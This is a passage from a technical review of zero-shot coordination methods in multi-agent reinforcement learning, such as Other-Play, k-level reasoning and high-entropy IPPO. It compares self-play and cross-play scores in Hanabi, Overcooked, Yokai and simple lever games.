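If φ and ψ are both random, applying one after the other is equally likely to give any of the 120 relabellings, whatever ψ was. The average is therefore the same as if each player had separately picked one of the 120 versions of the policy at random before the game. So a code's Other-Play score is the average score of two strangers who have both learned that code, each in randomly chosen colours.

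Other-Play changes which policy is chosen in the three-action game that Forkel and colleagues describe. Always choosing the first action scores 2 in self-play. When paired with a randomly relabelled copy of itself, this policy scores 2 half the time and −2 the other half, so its Other-Play score is 0. Always choosing the third, safe action scores 1 in both cases, so Other-Play selects it.

### How much of the gap do colour codes explain?

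Hu and colleagues trained twelve SAD agents with Other-Play, using the same four network designs as before. They also trained agents with the auxiliary card-prediction task.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 21.09 |
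| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores are all close to 24, so agents without private colour codes can play just as well with copies of themselves. Other-Play removes 12.84 points, or 60%, of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores for plain SAD. When SAD is trained with the auxiliary task, Other-Play removes 4.45 of the 6.44 points, or 69%.

The effects of Other-Play and the auxiliary task must overlap, so these figures don't mean that colour codes cause 60% of the collapse and something else causes the other 40%. The auxiliary task uses no information about symmetries, yet on its own it removes 15.01 points, or 70% of the gap. If the two effects simply added up, they would remove almost 28 points from a gap of 21. Hu and colleagues think the auxiliary task encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions, which would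 leave less room for private codes of any kind, including colour codes.

How much of the gap between self-play and cross-play comes from the game's symmetries also depends on the learning method. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) added Other-Play with all 120 colour relabellings to IPPO. The average cross-play score of five agents rose from 4.02 to 8.61 while the self-play score stayed near 24, so the gap shrank by only about a quarter.

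Strict scoring, which Muglich and colleagues used, can make a cause look less important than it is. Suppose two agents disagree about both colour hints and rank hints, and either disagreement alone would make them lose all three lives. If the colour disagreement is removed, they still score zero, so colour codes would seem to contribute nothing to the failure. If the rank disagreement were removed first, ranks would look unimportant instead.

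### Conventions that treat all colours alike

Hu and colleagues' best Other-Play agent often gave colour hints to tell its partner to save a card. Its worst partner was an Other-Play agent that used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours cannot turn one convention into the other, so Other-Play training never pairs them.

The agent with the fifth-card convention is probably the one whose removal raises the cross-play average so sharply. For the average to rise this much, the removed agent must have scored only about half a point with the other eleven. If they are the same agent, one incompatible convention accounts for about 3 of the remaining 8.6 points.

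Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from a fundamental problem with Other-Play rather than imperfect training. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best learning rule two designers could agree on if they shared no labels for the game. Their proof assumes that only one policy gets the highest Other-Play score, or at least that all the best policies work well with each other. Treutlein and colleagues show that this assumption can fail in a game with two levers and two rounds.

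In each round, both players pull a lever, and the team earns 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Before the second round, each player sees which lever the other pulled in the first. Other-Play relabels the levers at random, so the players can only match by chance in the first round. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again. If they do, they can match again by both repeating the same lever or both switching to the other one, which is the ambiguity that Goyal and Janssen described.

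| Players' habits after a match | Round 1 | Round 2 after a match | Round 2 after a mismatch | Average total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both repeat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One repeats, one switches | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Repeating and switching both get the highest possible Other-Play score. Swapping the lever names for the whole game leaves each policy unchanged, so neither is a relabelled version of the other. Swapping them only in the second round would turn one policy into the other, but Other-Play keeps the same labels throughout a game.

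Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies on this game with Other-Play. All of them scored close to the maximum, but 50.94% of the runs learned one policy and 49.06% the other. The average cross-play score among ten of the runs was −0.03 instead of 0.5. Better optimisation would not have helped, because the training had already worked.

The same may be true of Hanabi, where agents can refer back to earlier moves in far more ways. But adding the auxiliary task reduced Other-Play's gap from 8.61 points to 1.99 without adding any symmetries, so the larger gap is not a fixed limit of the method. A direct test would pair each Other-Play agent with recoloured copies of itself. If an agent scored 24 with its copies but 15 with agents from other runs, colour codes could not explain the difference. Hu and colleagues do not report such a test.

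### Choosing between equally good policies

Treutlein and colleagues extend Other-Play with a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies, gives each one a number and keeps the policy with the highest number. If all designers calculate the numbers the same way and train enough policies, the policies they keep will be compatible.

Treutlein and colleagues calculated each policy's number with an untrained neural network with random weights. The network assigned a value to each game record, and a policy's number was its average value over many games. In the records, they replaced the names of levers with the order in which the levers first appeared, so that designers with different labels would get the same result. The average cross-play score was −0.03 with one policy per designer, 0.14 with two, 0.48 with four, and 0.50, the best possible score, with eight or more.

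Treutlein and colleagues also prove that this method is optimal for a formal version of the problem, in which each designer receives the same game under random labels. But the designers must all use the same random network, which is itself an arbitrary convention, like agreeing in advance to pull the left lever. Only four of 20 random networks led to the policy of repeating a successful choice, the one most people would expect. A rule favoring simple policies would be easier to justify, because separate designers might come up with it independently.

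In some games, no tie-breaking rule leads to a sensible policy. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two players try to match on one of two levers in the first two rounds. In the third round only the first player has a task, which makes the players distinguishable. If they fail to match in the first round, they can guarantee a match in the second by having one player switch while the other stays, but the game gives them no basis for choosing who switches.

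Every policy with the highest Other-Play score assigns the job to one particular player. These policies score 2 with copies of themselves, but Treutlein and colleagues' agents averaged 0.90 in cross-play. Players who tossed a coin after a mismatch and repeated their choice after a match would average 1.5 with strangers who did the same. Other-Play doesn't learn this policy because 1.5 is less than 2, and a tie-breaking rule can't select it because it isn't one of the tied policies.

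Treating more things as interchangeable can rule out useful agreements as well as arbitrary ones. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, in its standard form, allows separate relabellings in each round, which would make repeating and switching equivalent in the two-lever game. But Treutlein and colleagues point out that with ten levers, a match leaves one lever to repeat and nine to switch to, so Other-Play correctly selects repeating. Under Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the players must choose at random in both rounds. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, the Other-Play policy averages −0.7 over the two rounds and random choice averages −1.6.

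### Building up from random play

Another approach does not use symmetries and instead builds policies in levels, starting from a player that chooses legal moves at random. A random player favours no colour, and its moves reveal nothing beyond their literal result. In k-level reasoning, each agent learns to play well with the agent one level below. In the related cognitive hierarchy method, each agent learns to play well with the agents at all lower levels.

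Hu and colleagues tried both cognitive hierarchies and k-level reasoning, and neither worked. After five levels, their cognitive hierarchy agents scored 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. Their k-level agents improved unevenly over ten levels, scoring 10.26 in self-play and 6.87 in cross-play at level 9 but only 6.54 and 2.05 at level 10. These agents played too poorly to show much about why strong agents fail to coordinate in cross-play.

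The two populations that Hu and colleagues trained used different colour codes but still scored about 20 points together, probably because they seldom gave colour hints. So the damage from a private code depends on how often the agents use it.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, later made k-level training work, mainly by training all the levels at the same time. In the usual version, each level trains for 24 hours and then stays fixed while the next one learns from it. In the new version, five levels train in parallel for 24 hours and regularly receive updated copies of the level below. They also trained a final agent to play well with all the levels, giving it more practice with the highest two. They compared these methods with their own Other-Play agents, with five training runs per method.

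| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Five levels, one after another | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| Five levels at the same time | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| The same, with a final agent trained on all levels | 23.40 | 23.29 |

The last method has almost no gap between its self-play and cross-play scores, although the researchers never told the program which colours were interchangeable. A version of the cognitive hierarchy method with parallel training also did well, scoring 21.42 in cross-play.

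When levels are trained one after another, an agent can learn its fixed partner's peculiar habits. The level-5 agents scored 22.77 with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They bombed out in 0.4% of games with their training partners and in 19.8% of games with agents from other runs. When the levels were trained in parallel, the level-5 agents scored 23.47 with their training partners and 23.16 with level-4 agents from other runs, and they bombed out in 0.6% of games with the latter.

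Cui and colleagues think parallel training helps because the partner keeps changing. The partner starts out playing almost at random and becomes more predictable, so the agent above it sees more kinds of situations and can rely less on any one private meaning. They also trained a network to guess hidden cards from a level-1 agent's actions. Its predictions were less accurate when the actions came from ten versions of the agent saved during training than when they came only from the final version.

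In more than 90% of the games where the one-after-another agents bombed out, the agent expected a positive result from the fatal play and a negative result from safe moves. Cui and colleagues take these absurd estimates as a sign that the agents were in unfamiliar states. As in Overcooked, some of the loss may therefore come from poor preparation rather than from incompatible conventions.

Starting from random play doesn't solve every coordination problem. In Hu and colleagues' ten-lever game, all nine levers with a reward of 1 are equally good replies to a random partner. Level-1 agents from separate runs can choose different levers, and the higher-level agents in each run then copy that choice. In Hanabi, by contrast, all runs start from the same literal meaning of the hints.

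### A wider definition of symmetry

Muglich and colleagues keep the Other-Play method but expand the set of relabellings to include what they call expected return symmetries. An expected return symmetry only has to turn each of the best self-play policies into another that is just as good, whereas an ordinary symmetry must preserve every rule of the game.

Suppose two players can earn 1 point by both choosing action A, which gives the point immediately, or by both choosing action B, which gives it a round later. Swapping A and B changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. It is still an expected return symmetry, because it turns one best policy into the other. Training with this swap prepares an agent for a partner that has learned the other policy.

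The definition uses policies that choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected score after an action and α sets the amount of randomness. Without this condition, swapping two bad moves that the best policies never make would also count as a symmetry.

To find such symmetries in Hanabi, each designer first trains six ordinary self-play agents. The program picks two of the game's 20 actions, swaps them, and trains a second network to alter what the agents observe so that they still score well despite the swap. Muglich and colleagues tried 64 of the 190 possible swaps and kept the 11 transformations that best preserved the score. A single transformation lowered the average score of agents not used in the search only from about 24.0 to 23.3. Three in a row lowered it to 20.9, so the transformations are approximate symmetries at best.

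IPPO agents trained with Other-Play on 11 of these learned transformations scored 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents trained on the 120 colour relabellings. The self-play score was 23.74. Each designer had found its own transformations, so the result doesn't depend on a shared list.

This suggests that IPPO agents differ mostly in ways that changing colours can't undo. Alternatively, agents may become more robust in general because the learned transformations are imperfect, which makes their practice partners behave a little oddly. Comparing the learned transformations with equally large random distortions would help separate the two effects.

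The improved agents still use conventions. The agent with the best cross-play score in this group used rank hints to mean "play your fifth card", more consistently than the best agent trained with colour relabellings did. Since the group's cross-play score is so high, the agents from the other runs have probably learned something compatible. Agents from separate runs can therefore learn compatible conventions in which some hints aren't literal.

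The wider definition covers changes to the names of actions and observations, but *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that it keeps each player in the same role. It also cannot turn repeating a lever into switching levers in Treutlein and colleagues' two-lever game, so agents still clash there.

The method was also much less effective in OvercookedV2. In the simple kitchen where a cook can give up points to reveal the recipe, it raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, which is less than the value of one correct soup. The self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became worse at self-play.

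### When nothing is left to coordinate on

Removing arbitrary conventions doesn't help if the players have no other way to agree. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to show this. Two players have seven steps to consider five cards before each privately picks one, and they earn a reward of 1 if they pick the same card.

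Self-play agents learn a rule such as "always pick green", which works perfectly with copies of themselves but no better than chance with other agents. Other-Play randomly changes both the colours and positions that each player sees. This stops agents from learning such rules, but they then do no better than chance even with their own copies. The gap between self-play and cross-play disappears only because self-play gets worse.

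People in this situation could watch each other's eyes and settle on a card. Benintendi and colleagues give their agents a similar signal with a method called MATE. Each agent's network weights some parts of the image more than others, and its partner receives a map of these weights from the previous step. MATE also trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents still train with random relabellings, but the program translates the attention maps so that both players' maps refer to the same cards.

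With MATE, the agents matched in 87% of self-play games and 82% of cross-play games. Without the random relabellings, self-play was perfect but cross-play fell to chance. Cross-play was also at chance without the partner's attention map or without the training to attend to objects. So the signal helped agents that had not trained together only when training prevented private codes and tied attention to things both players could see.

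MATE adds a communication channel, so it is not a better solution to the original game. Without that channel, two strangers who share no names for colours or positions can't do better than one match in five. MATE also needs a program that identifies the relevant objects during training.

The advantage is less certain in OvercookedV2. In the simple demonstration kitchen, MATE averaged 132.2 in cross-play and Other-Play 116.8, but with standard errors of 3.0 and 10.9, the difference could be due to chance. The cooks' views overlapped in only about 262 of 400 steps, which limited what shared attention could do.

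The Other-Play score was far above the 47 that Gessler and colleagues reported for the same kitchen. Benintendi and colleagues attribute this to a change in the agents' view. Gessler and colleagues' agents saw their surroundings placed on a fixed map of the kitchen, while the new agents saw an image centred on themselves. With the fixed map, agents developed extra conventions tied to particular places, which swapping the ingredients did not prevent. The new view probably helps for other reasons too, since ordinary IPPO agents reached 104.2 in cross-play without relabelling.

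## How much does the collapse depend on the training method?

Some self-play agents work as well with agents from other training runs as with copies of themselves. Bard and colleagues found an early example in Rainbow, whose separate runs ended with nearly identical strategies. They did not publish scores for pairs of Rainbow agents from different runs, but *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* did. Under strict scoring, its five separately trained agents averaged 18.55 points with copies of themselves and 18.80 with one another. The worst of the ten pairs averaged 18.30.

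The response tables below show how closely two Rainbow agents agreed. Each entry is the share of rank hints after which an agent immediately played its newest card.

| Partner's hint | First Rainbow agent | Second Rainbow agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1s | 50% | 54% |
| 2s | 52% | 48% |
| 3s | 47% | 48% |
| 4s | 37% | 43% |
| 5s | 28% | 23% |

The second agent played its newest card on only 17% of all turns, so both agents treated most rank hints as a request to play that card. The rules of Hanabi don't give rank hints this meaning, so the agents had learned a convention, but the agents in every run learned the same one.

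Bard and colleagues offer two conjectures about why. The first is that Rainbow has almost no memory. Its input includes the last action and the current state of the game, including what past hints have revealed about each card, but not the order of earlier moves. It therefore can't learn conventions that depend on a longer history, which leaves fewer strategies to choose from.

The second conjecture is that separate Rainbow runs begin their real learning from almost the same point, even though their networks start with different random values. Rainbow estimates how many points each move will lead to. At first it plays mostly at random, so it loses all three lives and scores zero in almost every game, and the estimates in every run fall towards zero.

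Bard and colleagues did not test either conjecture. Agents from different runs of their other method, ACHA, played badly together. ACHA has a memory and learns differently from Rainbow, but it also trained for 20 billion turns, compared with Rainbow's 100 million. The extra training could have given ACHA agents time to develop more elaborate codes. The best ACHA agent scored about two points more than the best Rainbow agent in self-play.

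Estimating the value of moves isn't enough on its own to make runs agree, since SAD also learns this way and its agents averaged 2.52 in cross-play.

### Memory and network size

If Rainbow's runs agree because the agents can express so few strategies, agents with smaller networks should agree more often in general. One result from Hu and colleagues supports this. Among their twelve SAD agents trained with Other-Play, the three with the simplest network design worked together almost perfectly. As the networks became more complicated, cross-play scores fell and different strategies appeared.

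However, a small network was not enough to prevent the collapse, since agents with the simplest design also failed with other agents when trained without Other-Play. Each design had only three agents, so one unusual run could change the results.

Forkel and colleagues found evidence that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They trained Hanabi agents with IPPO, using networks with and without memory. They raised the entropy coefficient, which is the weight of the bonus for random play, in steps from 0.01 to 0.10. Agents without memory needed a much higher coefficient than agents with memory before those from separate runs became compatible. They suggest that an agent that sees only its latest observation struggles to work out what its partner means, so it has to rely on very specialised conventions.

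The three comparisons changed different things:

| Comparison | What differed | Which agents agreed better |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow and ACHA | Memory, learning method, length of training | Rainbow, which has almost no memory |
| SAD with Other-Play | Extra layer, shortcut around the memory | Those with the simplest network |
| IPPO | Memory, and whether one network both chooses moves and estimates scores | Those with memory |

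Hu and colleagues' networks all had the same two memory layers. They differed in size but not in how much of the game they could remember, so the result doesn't conflict with the other two. The disagreement is between Rainbow and IPPO. Removing the memory from IPPO made runs less compatible, so a lack of memory probably doesn't explain Rainbow's consistency by itself. The similar starting point, the shorter training or some interaction between them may matter more. Training Rainbow with a memory, and for longer, would help settle the question.

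### How a bonus for randomness removes the lean

The entropy of a policy in a given situation measures how random its choice is:

H = − Σ π(a) log π(a)

π(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The entropy is zero if the agent always chooses the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. During training, IPPO adds the entropy, multiplied by the entropy coefficient α, to what the agent tries to maximise. Researchers normally use a small entropy bonus to stop an agent from settling on a poor strategy too soon.

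In the two-lever game, the bonus can also stop the agent from settling on a lever. Without it, any small lean to the left or right grows. With p again the probability of pulling left and θ the number that controls it, adding the bonus for both players gives

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) · (4p − 2 − 2αθ)

The new term, −2αθ, pulls θ back towards zero, where the choice is an even coin toss. Close to zero, this becomes

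dθ/dt ≈ (1 − 2α) · θ/4

If α is below 1/2, a small lean still grows, though more slowly. If α is above 1/2, the lean shrinks. The threshold in this game is therefore 1/2. Solving the full equation shows where training ends up:

| Entropy coefficient | How often both copies pull their favoured lever |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 85.5% |
| 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.5 or more | 50% |

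Below the threshold, training has two possible endpoints, one for each lever, and the random starting value determines which one it reaches. The endpoints move closer together as α rises and merge at the threshold.

### The entropy theorem

Forkel and colleagues prove that every finite Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. For any coefficient above it, training leads to the same symmetry-equivariant policy whatever the starting values. Two runs would therefore produce identical agents, with no gap between self-play and cross-play.

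The theorem covers an idealised kind of training. The program knows the exact gradient and follows it continuously instead of in separate steps. The policy is a lookup table with one number θ for each action in each possible history, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

The proof starts with training that maximizes only entropy. Such training has a single resting point, where every action is equally likely, and converges to it from any starting policy. When the entropy coefficient is very high, the game's rewards are small by comparison, so they shift this resting point slightly but do not create a second one. The entropy bonus also pulls extreme policies back, so training from any starting policy eventually comes close to the resting point and then converges to it.

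The policy is symmetric because training has only one such resting point. Relabelling a policy relabels its gradient in the same way, so if training comes to rest at a policy, it must also come to rest at any relabelled version of it. The two versions must therefore be the same policy.

Forkel and colleagues first published the theorem in November 2025. That version also covered training in separate steps with noisy gradient estimates, which is much closer to what real programs do. They later found a mistake in that part of the proof and could not repair it. They still conjecture that the claim is true, but the current theorem guarantees convergence only for exact, continuous training. It also does not cover neural networks, so experiments are needed to test whether the method works in practice.

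The way the program counts entropy also matters. In the theorem, the bonus rewards an agent for choosing randomly in the situations it reaches, but not for seeking out situations that allow more randomness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, another common method, rewards both. Forkel and colleagues show how this can backfire in the game with two risky actions and a safe one. Suppose players who match on a risky action get an extra round, in which they choose among ten actions that do nothing. Those choices add entropy, so raising the coefficient gives the players more reason to agree on one of the risky actions.

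### Choosing the most probable action after training

A policy this random plays badly, so after training Forkel and colleagues make the agent always take its most probable action, which they call greedifying the policy.

This works because of how the probabilities settle. Write Q(a) for the average score that follows from action a, given how both players currently behave. At the resting point,

π(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)/α)

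A better action is therefore always more probable, however high the coefficient α. With α = 8, for example, an agent choosing between actions worth 7 points and 1 point picks the better one only 68% of the time during training, but every time after training.

Choosing the most probable action does not help in the two-lever game, because both levers are equally good and equally probable. In a real program, a tiny leftover difference would decide which lever each agent pulls, so different runs could again end up with different levers. The method helps only if some action is clearly better when partners treat interchangeable options alike.

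Hanabi has many such actions. A hint's literal content is true even if a partner chose the hint at random, but a private code is reliable only if the partner follows it consistently. Constant randomness during training therefore probably makes private codes less rewarding, which would explain why agents trained this way agree so well.

### High entropy in Hanabi

Forkel and colleagues first trained four two-player agents at each of the ten coefficients from 0.01 to 0.10. For their ordinary memory network, 0.05 gave the best cross-play score. Because picking the best of ten results could overstate the method's performance, they trained new sets of four agents with that coefficient before reporting a score. They also used 0.05 for three and four players, and 0.08 for five.

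The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores. The second network design processes public information separately from the other players' hands. For comparison, Forkel and colleagues wrote their own version of off-belief learning, which builds conventions up from literal play.

| Players | High entropy, ordinary network | High entropy, public–private network | Off-belief learning |
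|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 | 24.35 / 24.30 |
| 3 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 | 24.48 / 24.47 |
| 4 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 | not tested |
| 5 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 | not tested |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the ordinary network had averaged 15.45 in cross-play with two players and about 0.3 with four or five. Ordinary self-play with one changed setting now matches or beats methods designed for coordination between separately trained agents. In the two-player game, it beats the previous best published score of 24.30. In the three-player game, off-belief learning scored higher than the ordinary network but lower than the public–private one.

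The change lowers the ordinary network's self-play scores only slightly, by 0.03 points with two players and 0.77 with five. A two-player run takes a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor, while six levels of off-belief learning take more than 240.

The four- and five-player scores again come from a single combination of training runs per method, so their exact values are uncertain, but a rise from 0.3 points to more than 21 is too large to dismiss.

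Designers would not have to agree on the exact coefficient. Forkel and colleagues also paired two-player agents trained with different coefficients, and these agents were almost perfectly compatible as long as both coefficients were high and close to each other.

### Another setting that matters

The right coefficient depends on the rest of the training program. IPPO estimates whether a move turned out better than expected, and a setting called λ controls how. The estimate uses the network's own prediction of the score one step later when λ = 0, and the points the team goes on to score when λ = 1. Values in between mix the two.

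Forkel and colleagues trained four two-player agents for each combination of λ and entropy coefficient. Each entry again gives the self-play score and then the cross-play score.

| λ | Coefficient 0.01 | Coefficient 0.05 | Coefficient 0.10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
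| 0.9 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

A coefficient of 0.05 gives excellent cross-play scores with λ = 0.9, the value in the main experiments, but an average of only 16.18 with λ = 0.8. With λ = 1, even the lowest coefficient leaves a gap of just 0.38 points. Some of the lowest averages have standard errors of 6 to 10 points, so their order means little. For λ = 0.5 to 0.9, self-play scores are all above 24 while cross-play scores range from 5.58 to 24.48, so a high self-play score does not imply a high cross-play score.

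Forkel and colleagues think the cause is inaccurate predictions. Early in training, the network might happen to predict slightly more points after a red hint than after a blue one. A program that relies heavily on this prediction will treat the two colours differently, even though they are equivalent in the game. Actual scores are noisier but have no such bias towards red. This explanation also fits Bard and colleagues' second conjecture about Rainbow, because runs whose estimates all start near zero begin with less of this kind of bias.

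If λ and the coefficient are both too high, the gap disappears because all the agents play equally badly, scoring 10 to 15 points with any partner.

### When high entropy destroys the policy that players need

The Cat and Dog game shows a basic limit of the method. Forkel and colleagues found that when showing Bob the animal carries a 3-point penalty, agents learned to show it with coefficients of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5. With coefficients from 7.5 to 7.9, Alice still preferred to show the animal, but Bob still had a private interpretation of the light. This did no harm as long as Alice never used the light.

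They then raised the penalty for revealing from 3 points to 8. Revealing is still the best policy without a private code, since it earns 2 points and bailing out earns 1. But Alice learned to bail out when the coefficient was high enough to prevent light codes.

The formula for the action probabilities shows why. With α = 8.1, a Bob who has just seen the animal names it correctly only 71% of the time. He bails out 23% of the time and names the wrong animal 6% of the time. The team therefore earns an average of 6.7 points before the deduction for revealing the animal. If the deduction is 3 points, the team keeps 3.7, which is better than bailing out. If it is 8 points, the team loses 1.3.

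A lower coefficient would make Bob more reliable. By the same calculation, if revealing loses Alice 8 points, it becomes worthwhile only when α is below about 4. But a small lean towards one of the light codes grows whenever α is below about 8, so no coefficient leads to the policy that strangers need. If revealing loses her 3 points, the useful range of α is about 8 to about 17.

High entropy can also lead players to ignore a unique option. Forkel and colleagues describe a three-action game in which players score only if they choose the same action. Matching on either of the first two earns 3 points, and matching on the third earns 2. Strangers should choose the third action, because it is the only one they can single out. But against a partner who chooses almost at random, the first two actions earn more on average, so high-entropy training favours them equally. Players who then pick one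 of the two at random match half the time and average 1.5 points.

Hu and colleagues' ten-lever game has the same structure. With a random partner, an agent earns 0.1 on average by choosing any of the nine ordinary levers and 0.09 by choosing the unique one. High-entropy agents would therefore prefer the ordinary levers, whereas agents trained with Other-Play learn to choose the unique one.

### Tests outside Hanabi

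In the original Overcooked kitchens, as in Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as the entropy coefficient rose. In some kitchens, cross-play scores kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, fifty times the lowest value in their Hanabi experiments. In Overcooked, high entropy may help by preparing agents for unfamiliar states as well as by discouraging conventions. A cook who often moves at random leaves objects in odd places, so both copies get practice in situations that a stranger might create.

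Yokai is the exception, since its gap closed only once the agents could no longer play well. Forkel and colleagues suggest that coordination may be impossible above the threshold in this game, at least with their other settings. Heavy randomness probably makes a partner's moves too unreliable to reveal the colours of hidden cards.

Benintendi and colleagues, who include two members of Forkel's team, tried the same method in three more games. In the game where two players must pick the same card out of five, cross-play scores never rose above chance, even with the coefficient raised to 100,000. The gap between self-play and cross-play remained when agents took their most probable action. As with the two equal levers, tiny differences between runs decide which card each agent picks.

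The second game was Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents must work together to collect each of eight apples on a 12-by-12 grid. They have only 50 steps, so they need to agree quickly on which apple to collect next. Ordinary IPPO scored 0.356 in self-play and 0.229 in cross-play. High entropy coefficients improved both scores, and several brought them close together, but the self-play score was always higher.

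In the simple demonstration kitchen of OvercookedV2, the results were mixed:

| Training method | Cross-play score | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary IPPO | 104.2 | 17.8 |
| Other-Play | 116.8 | 10.9 |
| High entropy, best coefficient for cross-play | 125.3 | 14.4 |

The high-entropy score is at least as good as the others, but chance could explain the differences. It is also the best result from a range of entropy coefficients, and Benintendi and colleagues do not report checking it with fresh runs. Forkel and colleagues did report such a check in Hanabi. Another coefficient produced the best self-play score, 208.6, but only 120.6 in cross-play. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed completely only after the extra randomness had made self-play much worse.

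High entropy thus works best in games where a good shared policy exists and remains worth following with an unreliable partner. Two-player Hanabi seems to be such a game. Ruhdorfer and colleagues proposed Yokai as a new test partly because near-perfect cross-play scores have made Hanabi less useful for comparing methods.

### Do different versions of the program agree?

Most of these cross-play scores come from agents trained with the same code. Separate designers would write their own programs, and the large effect of λ suggests that small differences between programs could change the scores a great deal.

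Wolski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Other-Play in Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of an IPPO program and trained eight agents with each, 176 in all. They began with three types of network, two with memory and one without, and two entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.05. They then varied other details:

- λ and the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count
- whether the size of learning steps shrinks during training
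- limits on how far one update can change the network or its predictions
- the method for drawing the network's starting values
- the number of hidden layers and the number of batches in each update

Wolski and colleagues kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough in self-play, all of which used networks with memory. They then compared cross-play between agents from the same version with cross-play between agents from different versions.

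| Partners | Average cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same version, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference of 0.04 points is negligible, so changing the program added no noticeable disagreement beyond that between seeds. For Other-Play in this game, the usual test with different seeds seems a fair substitute for the more demanding test with different programs, though the intervals still allow a true difference of roughly 0.3 points.

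The result applies to versions that produce competent agents. A detail that ruins self-play would also ruin cross-play, but a designer would notice the poor self-play score and fix the program. A detail is more worrying if it changes the conventions without lowering the self-play score, as λ does for ordinary IPPO in Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues also varied λ and found no such effect among the versions they kept. Other-Play may have protected the agents by ruling out some conventions that biased predictions would otherwise encourage.

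One team also made all 22 versions by changing selected details of one algorithm. Separate teams could differ in more basic ways, such as how they present the game to the network, which seems to have made a large difference to Other-Play in OvercookedV2. Wolski and colleagues did not vary anything of this kind.

Their study covers one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method, and they leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning or off-belief learning. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, the more complicated networks did agree less well under Other-Play, which is a reason for caution. Training a single agent in Yokai takes up to nine hours, so repeating the comparison for several games and methods would take thousands of hours of computing.

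## If separate training runs agree, do they also agree with people and other agents?

If every run of a method learns the same convention, cross-play scores between seeds will be high even if nobody else uses that convention.

In the two-lever game, training runs can agree more with each other while agreeing less with outsiders. Suppose a method learns to pull left in a share p of its runs, while everyone outside pulls right. Two separate runs then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a run matches an outsider with probability 1 − p. At p = 1/2, both figures are 0.5. If a change to the method makes every run pull left, the cross-play score between runs rises to 1 and the score with outsiders falls to 0. If the change makes every run pull right, both scores rise to 1. In either case, the score with outsiders no longer depends on which run is used.

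### Rainbow agents with hand-written partners

The five Rainbow agents, trained in separate runs, learned nearly the same strategy, but this shared convention was still private to them. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* also paired them with seven hand-written programs, most of them based on simple human strategies. The agents had scored almost 19 points with one another, but their averages with the seven programs ranged from 3.69 to 4.67.

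These averages are a little unfair because one of the programs moves at random and another plays badly on purpose. Without those two, the Rainbow agents average about 5.9. The other five programs average 14.8 when paired with one another, so they are not especially difficult partners.

Three of the five programs play a card only when they are certain that it fits. When a Rainbow agent gives a rank hint to mean "play your newest card", these partners will often keep the card. The other two programs play any card that is at least 60% likely to be playable, and they score about 8 with Rainbow, compared with 3.4 to 5.7 for the cautious three. A Rainbow agent may also make the opposite mistake and play its newest card when the hint was about an older one, which probably loses more points.

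The network could play well with these partners. The same kind of network averaged 14.5 with the five competent programs when it trained with all seven.

### The 2020 test with people

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with a self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot, without being told anything about either. The difficulty of a Hanabi game can depend heavily on the shuffle, so the researchers used each deck twice, with a different person and a different bot each time. They also alternated which bot came first.

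| | Self-play bot | Other-Play bot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average score with people | 9.15 | 15.75 |
| Standard error | 1.18 | 1.23 |
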